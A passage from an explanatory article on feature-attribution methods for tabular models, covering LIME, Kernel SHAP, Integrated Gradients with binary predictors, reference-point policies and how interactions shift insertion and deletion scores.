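The original LIME software, the lime package, handles tabular data differently. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) describes its default settings. The package divides each continuous predictor into four bins that hold equal shares of the training data. For each perturbed input, it picks a random bin for every predictor and draws a value from that bin. A predictor's switch is on if the drawn value is in the same bin as the target's value. The attribution of a is therefore the effect of being in the target's bin instead of the other three, and the calculation uses no reference point.

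Suppose the training values of a are spread evenly from 0 to 4, so the bins are 0 to 1, 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 4. The target has a = 1, at the top of the lowest bin. The average of a² is about 6.7 lower in that bin than in the other three, so leaving that bin has an attribution of +6.7. This is a reasonable estimate if the reference has a = 3, where the true effect is +8. If the reference has a = 0.5, the true effect is −0.75, but the attribution is still +6.7.

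Garreau and von Luxburg's *Explaining the Explainer* (2020) notes that the bins also remove any obvious link between LIME and the gradient, and mentions another package, iml, that doesn't use bins. A score for "LIME" on tabular data is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which software produced it.

Each explanation requires one prediction per perturbed input plus a small regression. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 perturbed inputs to explain a prediction from a random forest of 1,000 trees, which took less than three seconds on a laptop. Explaining a prediction from a large image classifier took about ten minutes.

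### Kernel SHAP

Kernel SHAP estimates Shapley values, which are used in cooperative game theory to divide a joint payoff among players. Here the players are the predictors and the payoff is the change in the prediction. The Shapley value of predictor j is the change in the prediction when j is switched from its target value to its reference value, averaged over every possible order of switching the predictors one at a time.

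Many orders share the same step, so the formula groups them by the set S of predictors that have already changed:

φⱼ = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × (v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S))

Here v(S) is the prediction at the hybrid point with the predictors in S changed to their reference values, |S| is the number of predictors in S, and the sum runs over every set that doesn't contain j. In the example, changing a first takes the prediction from 1 to 9, and changing it after b takes the prediction from 4 to 12. The increase is 8 in both cases, so the Shapley value of a is 8. Changing b increases the prediction by 3 in either order, so its Shapley value is 3.

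Shapley values and IG always agree in additive models, but they can differ when predictors interact. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(x₁, x₂) as the inputs go from (0, 0) to (1, 3). IG gives x₁ all the credit because x₁ is always the smaller input on the straight path. The Shapley values are ½ each because neither input changes the output until the other has changed too. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between the two answers somewhat subjective. An insertion test can't show which is better, since both orders give the curve 0, 0, 1.

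Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that a single regression can produce all n Shapley values. Kernel SHAP is the on/off form of LIME without a penalty and with particular weights:

π(S) = (n − 1) / [C(n, |S|) × |S| × (n − |S|)]

C(n, |S|) is the number of sets of that size. The weight is infinite when S is empty or contains every predictor, which forces the linear model to match the predictions at both the target and the reference, so the attributions satisfy completeness. Other weights would give different coefficients, and *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) notes that several choices of weight yield named quantities in game theory.

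The weights vary widely with the number of changed predictors. With 38 predictors, a set with one changed predictor has a weight of 1/38, while a set with 19 has a weight of about 3 in a trillion. A set with 37 has the same weight as a set with one, because the weights are symmetric between target and reference. LIME's weights are larger for inputs near the target, and Lundberg and Lee show that they generally don't recover the Shapley values.

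Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values by averaging over the data for "missing" predictors, rather than taking their values from a single reference point. These SHAP values explain how a prediction differs from the average prediction. For an insertion test, the missing values have to come from the same reference point x' that the test uses, as they did in the study by Hama and colleagues.

Computing exact Shapley values for n predictors takes 2ⁿ predictions, one for every subset of the predictors. The collision data have 16 predictors, so Hama and colleagues could evaluate the model at all 65,536 hybrid points for each explanation. The housing data have 38 predictors and about 275 billion hybrid points, so Hama and colleagues sampled 120,000 of them, or about one in 2.3 million. This sample is 240 times the number of path points they used for IG, although a gradient takes more computation than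 a prediction.

Some of that sampling may have been unnecessary. A predictor with the same value at both points can't change the prediction, so only the predictors that differ count towards the exponent. Hama and colleagues required their housing pairs to differ in at least 12 predictors. For a pair that differs in exactly 12, evaluating all 4,096 hybrid points would give the exact answer. The exact calculation takes less computation than 120,000 samples for pairs that differ in up to 16 predictors.

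### Cheaper Shapley values

A simple alternative to the regression is to sample random orders of the predictors. Each order takes n + 1 predictions, the same as an insertion curve, and gives one estimate for every predictor. With 38 predictors, 120,000 predictions would be enough for about 3,100 orders. Sarpong and Commey note that the average of these estimates is unbiased and that its variance is inversely proportional to the number of orders. Halving the typical error therefore takes four times as many predictions. Lundberg and Lee found that their regression needed fewer predictions for similar accuracy, and Sarpong and Commey describe a later, unbiased version of Kernel SHAP.

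*TreeGrad-Ranker* (Li, Yu and Low, 2026) cites several newer sampling methods from 2023 and 2024, as well as neural networks trained to predict Shapley values directly. These methods reduce the computation needed for approximations, but exact values are still infeasible to compute for a general model with many predictors.

Decision trees are an exception because a tree uses only a few predictors on the way to each leaf, so an algorithm can work through the leaves instead of all 2ⁿ sets of predictors. Sarpong and Commey give the running time of the standard algorithm, TreeSHAP, as proportional to TLD² for T trees with L leaves and depth D. For 500 trees with 64 leaves and a depth of 6, that is about 1.2 million basic steps. Linear TreeShap, from 2022, takes time proportional to TLD, which reduces this to about 190,000 steps.

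Li and colleagues found that this faster algorithm relies on a matrix that greatly magnifies rounding errors. Its error was up to 10¹⁵ times that of their own algorithm, TreeGrad-Shap, which is equally fast. An error that large could easily change the order of the predictors, so for deep trees the improvement in stability may matter more than the earlier gain in speed.

However, these tree algorithms can't simply replace Kernel SHAP in an insertion test. Li and colleagues fill in missing predictors according to how many training examples went down each branch of the tree, so the attributions are exact Shapley values for a comparison that doesn't involve x'. TreeSHAP also has a version that takes the missing values from a reference dataset, and a dataset containing only x' would make it match the test.

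## How are binary predictors and reference points handled?

In the Bangalore housing model, 36 of the 38 predictors are binary, such as whether a house has a gym. Kernel SHAP and the on/off form of LIME handle these easily because they run the model only at hybrid points, where every amenity is either present or absent. IG runs the model along the straight line from the target to the reference, so the midpoint may represent a house with half a gym. The training data contain no such house, so they don't determine what the prediction should be.

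The plain gradient has a milder version of this problem, because the slope at the target depends on predictions for slightly more or less than one gym. DeepLIFT doesn't need fractional inputs, because it runs the network only on the two end points.

### Casting, interpolating and jumping

Hama and colleagues consider three ways to extend IG to binary predictors. The simplest is *casting*, which treats a binary predictor as a real number between 0 and 1 and passes it to the model unchanged. Many models already convert binary predictors to real numbers. Casting requires one gradient per path point, regardless of the number of binary predictors.

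*Multilinear interpolation* ignores the model's own predictions between 0 and 1 and uses weighted averages of its predictions at the real values instead. For two binary predictors a and b, the interpolated model is

g(a, b) = (1 − a)(1 − b) f(0, 0) + a(1 − b) f(1, 0) + (1 − a)b f(0, 1) + ab f(1, 1)

At the four real combinations, g equals f. Halfway along both predictors, each of the four predictions has a weight of ¼. With m binary predictors, the formula is

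g(x) = Σ_u f(1 for u, 0 for the other binaries, continuous values from x) × Π_{j in u} xⱼ × Π_{j not in u} (1 − xⱼ)

The sum runs over all 2ᵐ subsets u of the binary predictors, and both products run over binary predictors only. IG then explains g instead of f.

Interpolation is attractive because, if every predictor is binary, IG on g gives exactly the Shapley values. This follows from a result in Sun and Sundararajan's *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (2011) for sums of products where no variable appears twice in the same product. *Model free variable importance for high dimensional data* (2022) notes that the result also covers the terms in g, which are products of some variables with one minus others.

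IG and Shapley values can differ when a binary predictor b interacts with a continuous predictor c. An example is the term b × c², with both predictors going from 0 to 1. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn show that IG divides such a product in proportion to the exponents, so b gets ⅓ and c gets ⅔, while the Shapley values are ½ each. Interpolating linearly between b = 0 and b = 1 doesn't change these values, because the term is already linear in b.

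As with exact Shapley values, only the predictors that differ between x and x' add to the computation needed for interpolation. If neither house has a gym, the gym's value is 0 along the whole path, so every term of g with the gym switched on has zero weight. If both houses have one, the terms with the gym switched off have zero weight instead. Either case removes half the terms. The gym's attribution is zero because IG multiplies its average slope by a change of zero. If 12 of the 36 binary predictors differ, 2¹² = 4,096 terms remain at each path point, compared with about 69 billion if all 36 differ.

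*Jumping* keeps the straight path for the continuous predictors but switches each binary predictor from its old value to its new one in a single step. The change in the prediction at that step is the binary predictor's attribution. With one binary predictor, halfway along the path is a natural place to jump, but no axiom requires it. For b × c², jumping halfway gives b ¼ of the credit and c ¾, while jumping at the end gives b all of it.

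With m binary predictors, there are m! possible orders for the jumps, even if they all happen at the midpoint. Twelve predictors have 479,001,600 orders. Averaging over them is less work than that number suggests, because the orders all pass through the same 4,096 combinations. The following costs are for two houses that differ in twelve amenities, floor area and number of bedrooms, with 500 path points:

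| Approach | Model evaluations for one explanation |
|---|---|
| Casting | 500 |
| Jumping at the midpoint, averaged over all orders | 500 + 4,096 = 4,596 |
| Exact Shapley values | 2¹⁴ = 16,384 |
| Interpolating | 500 × 4,096 = 2,048,000 |

Interpolation takes a lot of computation here because the 4,096 predictions change whenever floor area or the number of bedrooms changes, so the model has to recompute them at every point on the path. Computing the Shapley values directly would be simpler.

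Hama and colleagues chose casting because the computation for the other two methods grows exponentially with m. That's a strong reason to use casting for pairs of houses that differ in most of their amenities, but a weak one for the collision data, where the only binary predictors are the charges of the two particles, so interpolation would need just four terms per path point.

### What casting can get wrong

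Suppose that a model should be f(a, b) = 2a + 3b, where b is binary, but that the trained version has an extra term:

k × a × b(1 − b)

This term is zero when b is 0 or 1, so it makes no difference for any real input, and no accuracy test on real data could detect it.

Let a and b both go from 0 to 1. The Shapley values use only the four hybrid points, where the extra term is zero, so they are still 2 and 3. Along IG's path, a and b both equal t, and the extra term adds

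- to a: ∫₀¹ k t(1 − t) dt = k/6
- to b: ∫₀¹ k t(1 − 2t) dt = −k/6

IG has moved k/6 of the credit from b to a. The attributions still add up to 5, so checking completeness wouldn't reveal the error.

If k is greater than 3, a ranks above b. With k = 6, the attributions of a and b are 3 and 2 instead of 2 and 3. The insertion curve becomes 0, 2, 5 instead of 0, 3, 5, and the insertion ABC falls from +0.5 to −0.5. The extra term never exceeds 0.89 along the path, less than half the smaller true effect.

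The error arises because a changes while b is between its real values. Without a, the term would be k × b(1 − b), which rises and falls back by the same amount, so b's attribution would be unaffected. Interpolation would also avoid the error, because it uses only the real values of b. How often trained models contain such terms has to be measured. IG with casting scored close to Kernel SHAP on both datasets that Hama and colleagues used, so any such errors probably didn't make the rankings much worse.

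### Models that can't take a fraction

Some models can't use casting because they look up a learned vector, called an embedding, for each category. In *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths*, Niwarthana, Tan and Rajapakse (2026) study a classifier that predicts Parkinson's disease from brain scans and 1,654 genetic variants. Each variant has the value 0, 1 or 2, and there is no vector for 0.5, so IG can't run on the raw values. It can run along a straight line between the vectors, but that has much the same weakness as casting, because the network receives blended vectors that weren't in its training data.

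Niwarthana and colleagues replace the single line with several shorter ones that pass through the genotypes of people in the training data. The two kinds of path ranked the variants quite differently, with a correlation of 0.41. In a deletion test that set the top-ranked variants to a reference state, the new path scored 0.39 and ordinary IG 0.48, where lower is better. Kernel SHAP, which uses no path and takes its missing values from real people, also scored 0.39. The study had only 217 subjects, and the nearest person in the data differed from a subject at 198 variants on average, so even the shorter lines pass through many combinations of genotypes that nobody has.

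Murphy and Shrestha's Reveal-IG method follows a path through probabilities instead of input values. It gives the model only feature values that occur in the training data, and gradually shifts probability towards the target's own value. For binary predictors, the average prediction along this path is the interpolated model g, with probabilities in place of the fractional inputs. Random sampling can estimate that average without summing 2ᵐ terms, but one explanation on a bike-rental dataset took about 1.5 seconds, compared with 1 to 3 milliseconds for IG. The experiments treated every feature as numeric, so they don't show how well the method works for categorical features.

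*Tabular Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) approximates each category with a vector of fractions so that gradients can pass through it. The method generates altered inputs that change a classifier's answer rather than computing attributions. *From Latent Biomarkers to Clinical Rules* (2026) calls gradient attribution undefined for categorical inputs and uses the network's attention weights for them instead. Those weights have no sign to show whether a change raises or lowers the prediction, so an ABC test couldn't use them to order the features.

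### Running the test on a mixed table

The steps below follow Hama and colleagues, except that step 2 groups categories. Their housing model leaves out the location column, which contains place names.

1. Standardise the continuous predictors by subtracting the training mean and dividing by the standard deviation. The housing model keeps its binary columns as 0 and 1, while the collision model standardises the charges too.
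2. Treat each category as one feature, even if the model stores it in several columns, and always change those columns together.
3. Choose a reference point x' for each target x by a fixed rule, and give the same x' to every method that accepts one.
4. Compute the attributions for the change from x to x'. For IG, cast the binary predictors. For input times gradient, replace zeros in the binary columns with −0.0001 to break ties, but keep the real zeros in the hybrid points.
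5. Rank all the features, including those with the same value at both points. Build the hybrid points and compute the two ABCs.
6. Repeat step 5 with random orderings as a control.

Standardising the predictors doesn't change IG's attributions if the model's predictions stay the same, because the slope and the predictor's difference from its reference value scale in opposite directions. It does change the plain gradient and any distance used to choose the reference point.

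Step 2 is needed because models often use one-hot encoding, which gives each category its own binary column. Suppose a table has separate columns for flat, terraced and detached houses. If the test changes one column at a time, turning a flat into a detached house creates an intermediate row marked as both or neither. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, describes the same problem with LIME, which can produce people with two occupations or none. In Patel's income model, the explanation methods receive 12 features, which the model's pipeline then encodes into 106 columns.

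For IG, the attribution of a group is the sum of its columns' attributions. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) also sums over columns to estimate the total effect of race. But *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) calls it a common misconception that this sum gives the Shapley value of the original category. *Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models* (2021) also notes that the two generally differ.

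For example, suppose a garden adds 6 to the price only when the "flat" column is 0 and the "detached" column is 1. The target is a flat without a garden, and the reference is a detached house with one. If all three columns are separate players, each gets 2, so house type gets 4 in total. If house type is a single player, it and the garden each get 3. Since the test changes all the columns in a group at once, Kernel SHAP should also treat them as one player.

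Keeping unchanged features in the ranking can also affect the comparison between methods. In the earlier example with a fourth predictor that has no effect, ranking that predictor correctly gave an insertion ABC of 15.5. IG, DeepLIFT and Kernel SHAP would rank an unchanged feature correctly because they give it an attribution of zero. The plain gradient might rank it first, because the model's output can have a steep slope with respect to a feature that doesn't change, and the ABC would then be only 8.5. If the test left out unchanged features, both rankings would score 10.

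Unchanged features are common in binary data, and *InstaSHAP* (2025) warns that they can hide interactions. If neither house has a gym, for example, the test can't show whether a gym would add more to the price of a large house than to the price of a small one. Hama and colleagues reduce this problem by requiring their pairs of houses to differ in many predictors.

### Three reference policies

A reference policy is the rule that assigns a reference point to each target. Hama and colleagues use three:

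| Policy | Reference point | Datasets | Predictors that differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | A real observation with similar inputs but a very different prediction | Housing and collisions | At least 12 of 38 (housing); all 16 (collisions) |
| One-to-one | A random observation | Collisions | 14.991 of 16 on average |
| Average | The mean of every predictor | Collisions | All 16 |

The *counterfactual policy* picks a reference from the held-out data, which consist of 391 houses or 2,000 collisions:

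1. Keep only the candidates that differ from the target in at least 12 predictors for houses, or in all 16 for collisions.
2. Of these, keep the 20 closest to the target.
3. Of these 20, choose the one with the largest difference in prediction from the target, in either direction.

The first rule makes the attribution problem harder, the second makes unrealistic hybrid points less likely, and the third ensures a substantial difference to explain. The first two partly conflict because, with ordinary Euclidean distance, each amenity that differs adds 1 to the squared distance between two houses. The 20 closest candidates will therefore tend to have few differences beyond the required 12. For collisions, the first rule requires both charges to be reversed.

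Choosing a nearby reference with a different prediction has a parallel in medical imaging. In *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025) ask for a reference image that is plausible, close to the original and free of evidence for the disease. They generate a healthy version of the patient's own image, which ideally differs only where the disease shows. Hama and colleagues instead use real observations and look for ones that differ from the original in many ways. This makes the test of a ranking harder but the explanation less focused.

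The *one-to-one policy* pairs the collisions at random, and each collision is the reference for its partner, so the 2,000 targets give only 1,000 distinct pairs. Most predictors are continuous and almost always differ within a pair, while on average one of the two charges differs.

The *average policy* uses the same reference for every target. Each real charge is +1 or −1, but the average is close to zero, which is physically impossible for these particles. This reference introduces fractional inputs into the hybrid points of the insertion test, Kernel SHAP and LIME, so the problem is no longer limited to IG. Averages can be even worse for categories. Patel points out that averaging category codes, such as those for occupation, can produce a code that matches no category. Patel therefore takes the missing values for Kernel SHAP from 40 real people.

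Because these choices can change the ranking, Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use attributions. It asks authors to state:

- the model and the output that they are explaining
- what counts as a feature, including any grouping of one-hot columns, and whether the attributions keep their signs
- the reference point, or the distribution it comes from and the number of samples
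- what it means for a feature to be absent, or how the method perturbs the inputs
- the path and number of steps, or the rule for sampling subsets
- which axioms the method satisfies
- the approximation budget, random seeds and uncertainty
- the result of a sanity check, such as whether the attributions change when the model's parameters are randomised
- at least one measure of faithfulness and one of stability
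- the known failure modes that apply

The checklist is a proposal rather than an agreed standard, and it has no separate item for binary predictors. The choice between casting, interpolating and jumping fits best under the item for the path. For the housing study, the path entry would be a straight line with 500 points, with binary predictors cast to real numbers.

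## How do interactions change the score?

In an additive model, the insertion and deletion ABCs are equal and a random ordering scores zero on average. Interactions can make both statements false. To measure the effect, Hama and colleagues split the difference between the two predictions into a separate part for every set of predictors.

### The anchored decomposition

As with Kernel SHAP, let v(S) be the prediction at the hybrid point where the predictors in S have their reference values and the rest have their target values. Then v(∅) is f(x), the prediction at the target.

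In the earlier example of an interaction, floor area and a gym together added 0.3 million rupees more than they did separately. With the target priced at 8.0 million, the calculation is

v(area and gym) − v(area) − v(gym) + v(∅) = 10.2 − 9.5 − 8.4 + 8.0 = 0.3

The same idea works for any set u. Let Δ_∅ = f(x), and let Δ_u be v(u) minus the Δ of every smaller set inside u. For a single predictor, this is the change in the prediction when that predictor alone changes. For three predictors, it is whatever remains of the joint change after subtracting the three single effects and the three pairwise interactions. Written out in terms of predictions, the definition becomes an inclusion-exclusion formula:

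Δ_u = Σ_{w ⊆ u} (−1)^(|u| − |w|) × v(w)

The definition also guarantees that the parts add up to the prediction at any hybrid point:

v(S) = Σ_{u ⊆ S} Δ_u

This is the *anchored decomposition*, with the target point as the anchor. *On decompositions of multivariate functions* (Kuo, Sloan and colleagues, 2010) gives general formulas for splitting a function of d variables into 2ᵈ terms like these. In game theory, the Δ_u are called Harsanyi dividends. Each dividend is split equally among the predictors in u, and a predictor's Shapley value is the sum of its shares. *Aumann-SHAP* (2026) uses the same terms to explain the difference between two points.

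An interaction depends on the two points as well as on the model. Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, work out the case of a product. If the model contains β × x₁ × x₂, the interaction is

Δ₁₂ = β × (x'₁ − x₁) × (x'₂ − x₂)

It is zero if either predictor has the same value at both points, and large if both predictors differ greatly between the points. The same model can therefore be almost additive for one pair of houses and far from additive for another.

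The single effects also depend on which point is the anchor. Take f = x₁ × x₂, with a target of (1, 2) and a reference of (3, 5). Starting from the target, the single effects are 4 and 3 and the interaction is 6. These add up to 13, the rise in f from 2 to 15. Starting from the reference, the single effects are −10 and −9, and the interaction is still 6.

### Why not ANOVA?

The analysis of variance (ANOVA) is a better-known way to separate single effects from interactions. It compares averages instead of individual points. For example, the effect of a floor area of 100 square metres is the average prediction for houses of that size minus the average for all houses. These averages require a probability distribution for the predictors, and the classical version also requires the predictors to be independent.

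Mase, Owen and Seiler (2019), in *Explaining black box decisions by Shapley cohort refinement*, point out that the anchored decomposition needs neither. It only requires the model's prediction at every hybrid point, which an insertion test requires anyway. Fumagalli and colleagues describe the decomposition as an ANOVA with all the probability on a single point.

Independence would be a poor assumption for the collision data, where each particle's transverse momentum can be calculated exactly from two of its other momenta. Some versions of ANOVA allow dependent predictors, but they have their own conditions. The version in *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) requires every combination of values within a box to have a probability density above some positive minimum. The collision data can't satisfy this condition because most combinations of momenta are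 impossible.

The anchored decomposition avoids these assumptions, but it relies on the model's predictions even where the hybrid points are unrealistic. Mase and colleagues give an example from a model of Boston house prices. The model predicted 28.38 for the target, 13.43 for the reference, and 14.17 for a hybrid point unlike anything in the training data. They think this unreliable prediction at the hybrid point is why crime had the largest Shapley value of any predictor. A large Δ_u can likewise come from extrapolation rather than from a pattern in the data.

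### The AUC in terms of interactions

Number the predictors by their position in the insertion order, and let last(u) be the position of the last member of u to change. Hama and colleagues prove that

AUC = Σ_u (n − last(u) + 1) × Δ_u

The sum runs over all 2ⁿ sets of predictors, with last(∅) = 0. The proof is short:

1. After k steps, the test has changed predictors 1 to k, so the prediction is the sum of Δ_u over every set u that lies within {1, …, k}.
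2. A set lies within {1, …, k} exactly when its last member is at position k or earlier.
3. Δ_u is therefore missing from the curve before step last(u) and present in every prediction from then on. That makes n − last(u) + 1 predictions.
4. Adding up all n + 1 predictions gives the formula.

(In the printed proof, x and x' are the wrong way round in the first line, but this doesn't affect the result.)

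The reference prediction f(x') is the sum of every Δ_u, so the area under the straight line is

AUL = (n + 1) × Δ_∅ + (n + 1)/2 × Σ_{u ≠ ∅} Δ_u

Subtracting this from the AUC gives

insertion ABC = Σ_{u ≠ ∅} ((n + 1)/2 − last(u)) × Δ_u

If there are no interactions, only the single predictors remain and this is the earlier formula for additive models.

A positive interaction adds nothing to the curve until all its features have been inserted, so a good insertion order puts them all early. A good order also delays a negative interaction, which only requires inserting one of its features late. The others can still go early if their own effects are positive.

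Delaying a predictor can also lower the score, though. In the earlier example with a target price of 10, the area adds 6, the bedrooms add 1 and the amenity subtracts 4. Suppose the area and the bedrooms also have an interaction of Δ. The order area, bedrooms, amenity has an insertion ABC of 10 whatever the value of Δ, because the interaction enters at position 2, where its weight is zero. Moving the bedrooms to the end gives 5 − Δ, which is higher only if Δ is below −5. With an interaction of −6, the score rises from 10 to 11, even though the amenity, which lowers the price, now comes before the bedrooms, which raise it on their own.

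### What does a random ordering score?

The formula shows that the average score of a random ordering depends only on the average value of last(u). Suppose u has k members, placed at random among n positions. The other n − k predictors fall into k + 1 gaps: one before the first member, one after the last, and one between each pair of neighbours. By symmetry, every gap has the same average length, (n − k)/(k + 1). The last member's average position is n minus the average length of the final gap:

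E[last(u)] = n − (n − k)/(k + 1) = k(n + 1)/(k + 1)

Hama and colleagues reach the same result by counting the possible positions. A single predictor is at (n + 1)/2 on average, the middle of the order. The later member of a pair is two thirds of the way along, at 2(n + 1)/3. Substituting the average position into the formula for the ABC gives

E[insertion ABC] = (n + 1)/2 × Σ_{u ≠ ∅} (1 − |u|)/(1 + |u|) × Δ_u

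Single predictors have |u| = 1, so their weight is zero, and the average for an additive model is zero. Every larger set has a negative weight, so a positive interaction lowers the average and a negative one raises it. If a model has both kinds, they can partly or completely cancel.

A random ordering takes longer to change both members of a pair than to change a single predictor. After m of the n steps, the chance that a particular predictor has changed is m/n, which rises in a straight line. The chance that both members of a pair have changed is m(m − 1)/(n(n − 1)), which stays below that line until the last step. A positive interaction therefore makes the average random curve bend below the straight line between its endpoints, and a negative one makes it bend above.

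This shift can be large when there are many predictors. In the housing model, with n = 38, each million rupees of pairwise interaction changes the average insertion ABC by 6.5 million in the opposite direction, or about 0.17 million per predictor. The weight of an interaction increases with the number of predictors involved. Before multiplying by (n + 1)/2, it is ⅓ for two predictors and ½ for three.

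### The deletion test and the combined score

The deletion test changes the predictors in the reverse order, so an interaction now takes effect when the test reaches the member that came *first* in the insertion order. Let first(u) be that member's position in the insertion order. The interaction is then present in first(u) of the predictions, and

deletion ABC = Σ_{u ≠ ∅} ((n + 1)/2 − first(u)) × Δ_u

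By symmetry, the first member is on average as far from the start of the order as the last member is from the end. Its average position is therefore n + 1 − E[last(u)], or (n + 1)/(|u| + 1), which gives

E[deletion ABC] = (n + 1)/2 × Σ_{u ≠ ∅} (|u| − 1)/(|u| + 1) × Δ_u

For a random ordering, the average deletion score is the negative of the average insertion score, so the combined score averages zero, whatever interactions the model has.

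This also follows without the decomposition. Because the combined score is the difference between the two AUCs, reversing a ranking only flips the score's sign. When rankings are drawn at random, each is as likely as its reverse, so their scores are distributed symmetrically around zero.

To check the formulas, give the area and the bedrooms in the earlier example an interaction of +3. The reference price rises from 13 to 16, and the six possible rankings score as follows:

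| Ranking, from the largest supposed rise | Insertion curve | Insertion ABC | Deletion ABC | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area, bedrooms, amenity | 10, 16, 20, 16 | 10 | 13 | 23 |
| Area, amenity, bedrooms | 10, 16, 12, 16 | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Bedrooms, area, amenity | 10, 11, 20, 16 | 5 | 8 | 13 |
| Bedrooms, amenity, area | 10, 11, 7, 16 | −8 | −2 | −10 |
| Amenity, area, bedrooms | 10, 6, 12, 16 | −8 | −5 | −13 |
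| Amenity, bedrooms, area | 10, 6, 7, 16 | −13 | −10 | −23 |
| Average | | −2 | +2 | 0 |

The formula for insertion gives the same average: (3 + 1)/2 × (−⅓) × 3 = −2. The single effects of 6, 1 and −4 change the individual scores but not the averages.

The best ranking scores higher on deletion (13) than on insertion (10), but it beats the average random ordering by slightly more on insertion (12) than on deletion (11). Similarly, a method that averaged −1 on insertion over many such pairs of houses would be better than chance, while one that averaged +1 on deletion would be worse.

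Insertion and deletion scores should therefore be compared with those of random orderings on the same pairs of points, not with zero. Hama and colleagues observed this shift when they paired the collisions at random, with random orderings averaging 3.795 on insertion and −3.797 on deletion.

*Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier* (2025) compared attribution methods for classifiers on several datasets and included a random control. SHAP and another method, MAPLE, had lower average insertion scores than the control.

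Random orderings have a combined score of zero on average, so zero is the right comparison, although a finite sample of them will vary around it. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) uses a similar difference between two areas for language models and also says random orderings should score close to zero. Its test stops after changing 20 per cent of the input, but the two areas still cancel on average because two random orderings have the same average curve at every step.

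The cancellation requires both curves to run between the same two points, and in image tests they often don't. Møller and colleagues consider optimising insertion AUC minus deletion AUC, but keep the convention of using blur for insertion and zeros for deletion. For the albatross photograph, insertion AUC is 0.740 with a blurred background and deletion AUC is 0.270 with a black one, so the conventional difference is 0.47. The difference is −0.07 with black for both tests and −0.24 with blur for both. The same ranking of pixels is therefore worse than chance on either background, but looks good when the two are mixed.

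Using one background for both tests fixes the chance level at zero, but the comparison between methods still depends on the background. Earlier researchers had proposed a combined score to remove that dependence. *Back to the Baseline* tested this score with more attribution methods and a wider choice of backgrounds, and found that the ranking of the methods wasn't entirely stable.

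## Does ranking by Shapley value give the best score?

Ranking by Shapley value does not always give the best score. In an additive model, each predictor's Shapley value equals its effect, so this ranking gives the highest possible insertion and deletion ABCs. When predictors interact, another ranking can score higher. Hama and colleagues show this with only three predictors, and also identify a family of models with interactions where the Shapley ranking is still the best.

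### A counterexample with three predictors

Suppose the prediction at the target is 0, and changing predictors 1, 2 and 3 alone raises it by 3, 2 and 1 respectively. Predictors 1 and 2 also have an interaction of −1.5, so changing both raises the prediction by 3.5 instead of 5. In a housing model, these two might be floor area and number of bedrooms, which partly measure the same thing.

The Shapley value gives each predictor its own effect plus an equal share of its interactions:

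- φ₁ = 3 − 0.75 = 2.25
- φ₂ = 2 − 0.75 = 1.25
- φ₃ = 1

The Shapley order is therefore 1, 2, 3, but swapping the last two predictors gives a better insertion score:

| Ranking | Insertion curve | Insertion AUC | Insertion ABC | Deletion curve | Deletion ABC | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 (Shapley) | 0, 3, 3.5, 4.5 | 11 | 2 | 0, 1, 3, 4.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 0, 3, 4, 4.5 | 11.5 | 2.5 | 0, 2, 3, 4.5 | −0.5 | 2 |

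Predictor 2 adds 2 if it changes before predictor 1, but only 0.5 if it changes afterwards. Its Shapley value is the average, 1.25. The insertion test changes predictor 1 first, so predictor 2 adds only 0.5, which is less than predictor 3 adds. In general, a Shapley value is a weighted average of a predictor's effect over 2ⁿ⁻¹ starting points, and an insertion curve uses just one of them.

The same failure occurs for any interaction between −2 and −1. If the interaction is weaker, the Shapley order is the best order for insertion. Just below −2, predictor 3 has a higher Shapley value than predictor 2, so the Shapley order and the best insertion order agree again.

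With two predictors, ranking by Shapley value always gives the best score. The Shapley values split the interaction equally, so the predictor with the larger effect on its own ranks first. The ranking can change only one point on the insertion curve, the prediction after the first step, and inserting that predictor first makes this prediction as high as possible.

### Increasing functions of additive models

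Some models have interactions only because of the scale of their output. Suppose a model predicts the logarithm of a price additively and then converts the result to rupees, so that each change multiplies the price. If the target costs 10, a larger floor area might multiply that by 1.6, and a missing amenity by 0.6. The floor area adds 6 if it changes first, but only 3.6 if the amenity changes first.

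The Shapley order is still optimal here. Hama and colleagues prove this for any model of the form f = h(a), where a is additive and h is strictly increasing. Logistic regression has this form, with h converting a weighted sum into a probability. Let γⱼ be the change in a when predictor j changes from its target value to its reference value. The proof goes as follows:

1. Suppose γᵢ is larger than γₖ. From any hybrid point where neither predictor has changed, changing i leads to a higher value of a than changing k, and therefore to a higher prediction.
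2. The difference φᵢ − φₖ is a weighted sum of these differences in prediction, and all the weights are positive. So φᵢ is larger than φₖ, and ranking by Shapley value is the same as ranking by γ.
3. Take any order in which a predictor with a smaller γ comes just before one with a larger γ. Swapping them changes only one point on the insertion curve and raises it.
4. Repeat the swaps until the order runs from the largest γ to the smallest. No swap lowers the AUC, so this order has the highest AUC.

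The same swaps lower the deletion curve, so the Shapley order maximises both ABCs.

Ranking by IG also gives this order for logistic regression. At every point on IG's path, the slope for predictor j is its weight in the sum times h′(a), which is the same for all predictors. The attribution is therefore γⱼ times a positive number that doesn't depend on j. IG thus gives the best possible score with no need to compute Shapley values.

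Hama and colleagues describe this result as covering any differentiable, increasing function of an additive model, but their proof assumes that a changes linearly along the path. IG can fail if the additive terms are curved. Take

f = exp(2.1x₁ − x₁² + x₂²)

with both predictors going from 0 to 1. The exponent rises by 1.1 because of x₁ and by 1 because of x₂, so x₁ should come first. The Shapley values, 3.73 and 3.44, put it first. IG gives 2.64 and 4.53, which is the wrong order. Most of the effect of x₁ comes early on the path, where the exponential is still shallow, and most of the effect of x₂ comes later, where it is steep.

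### The combined score

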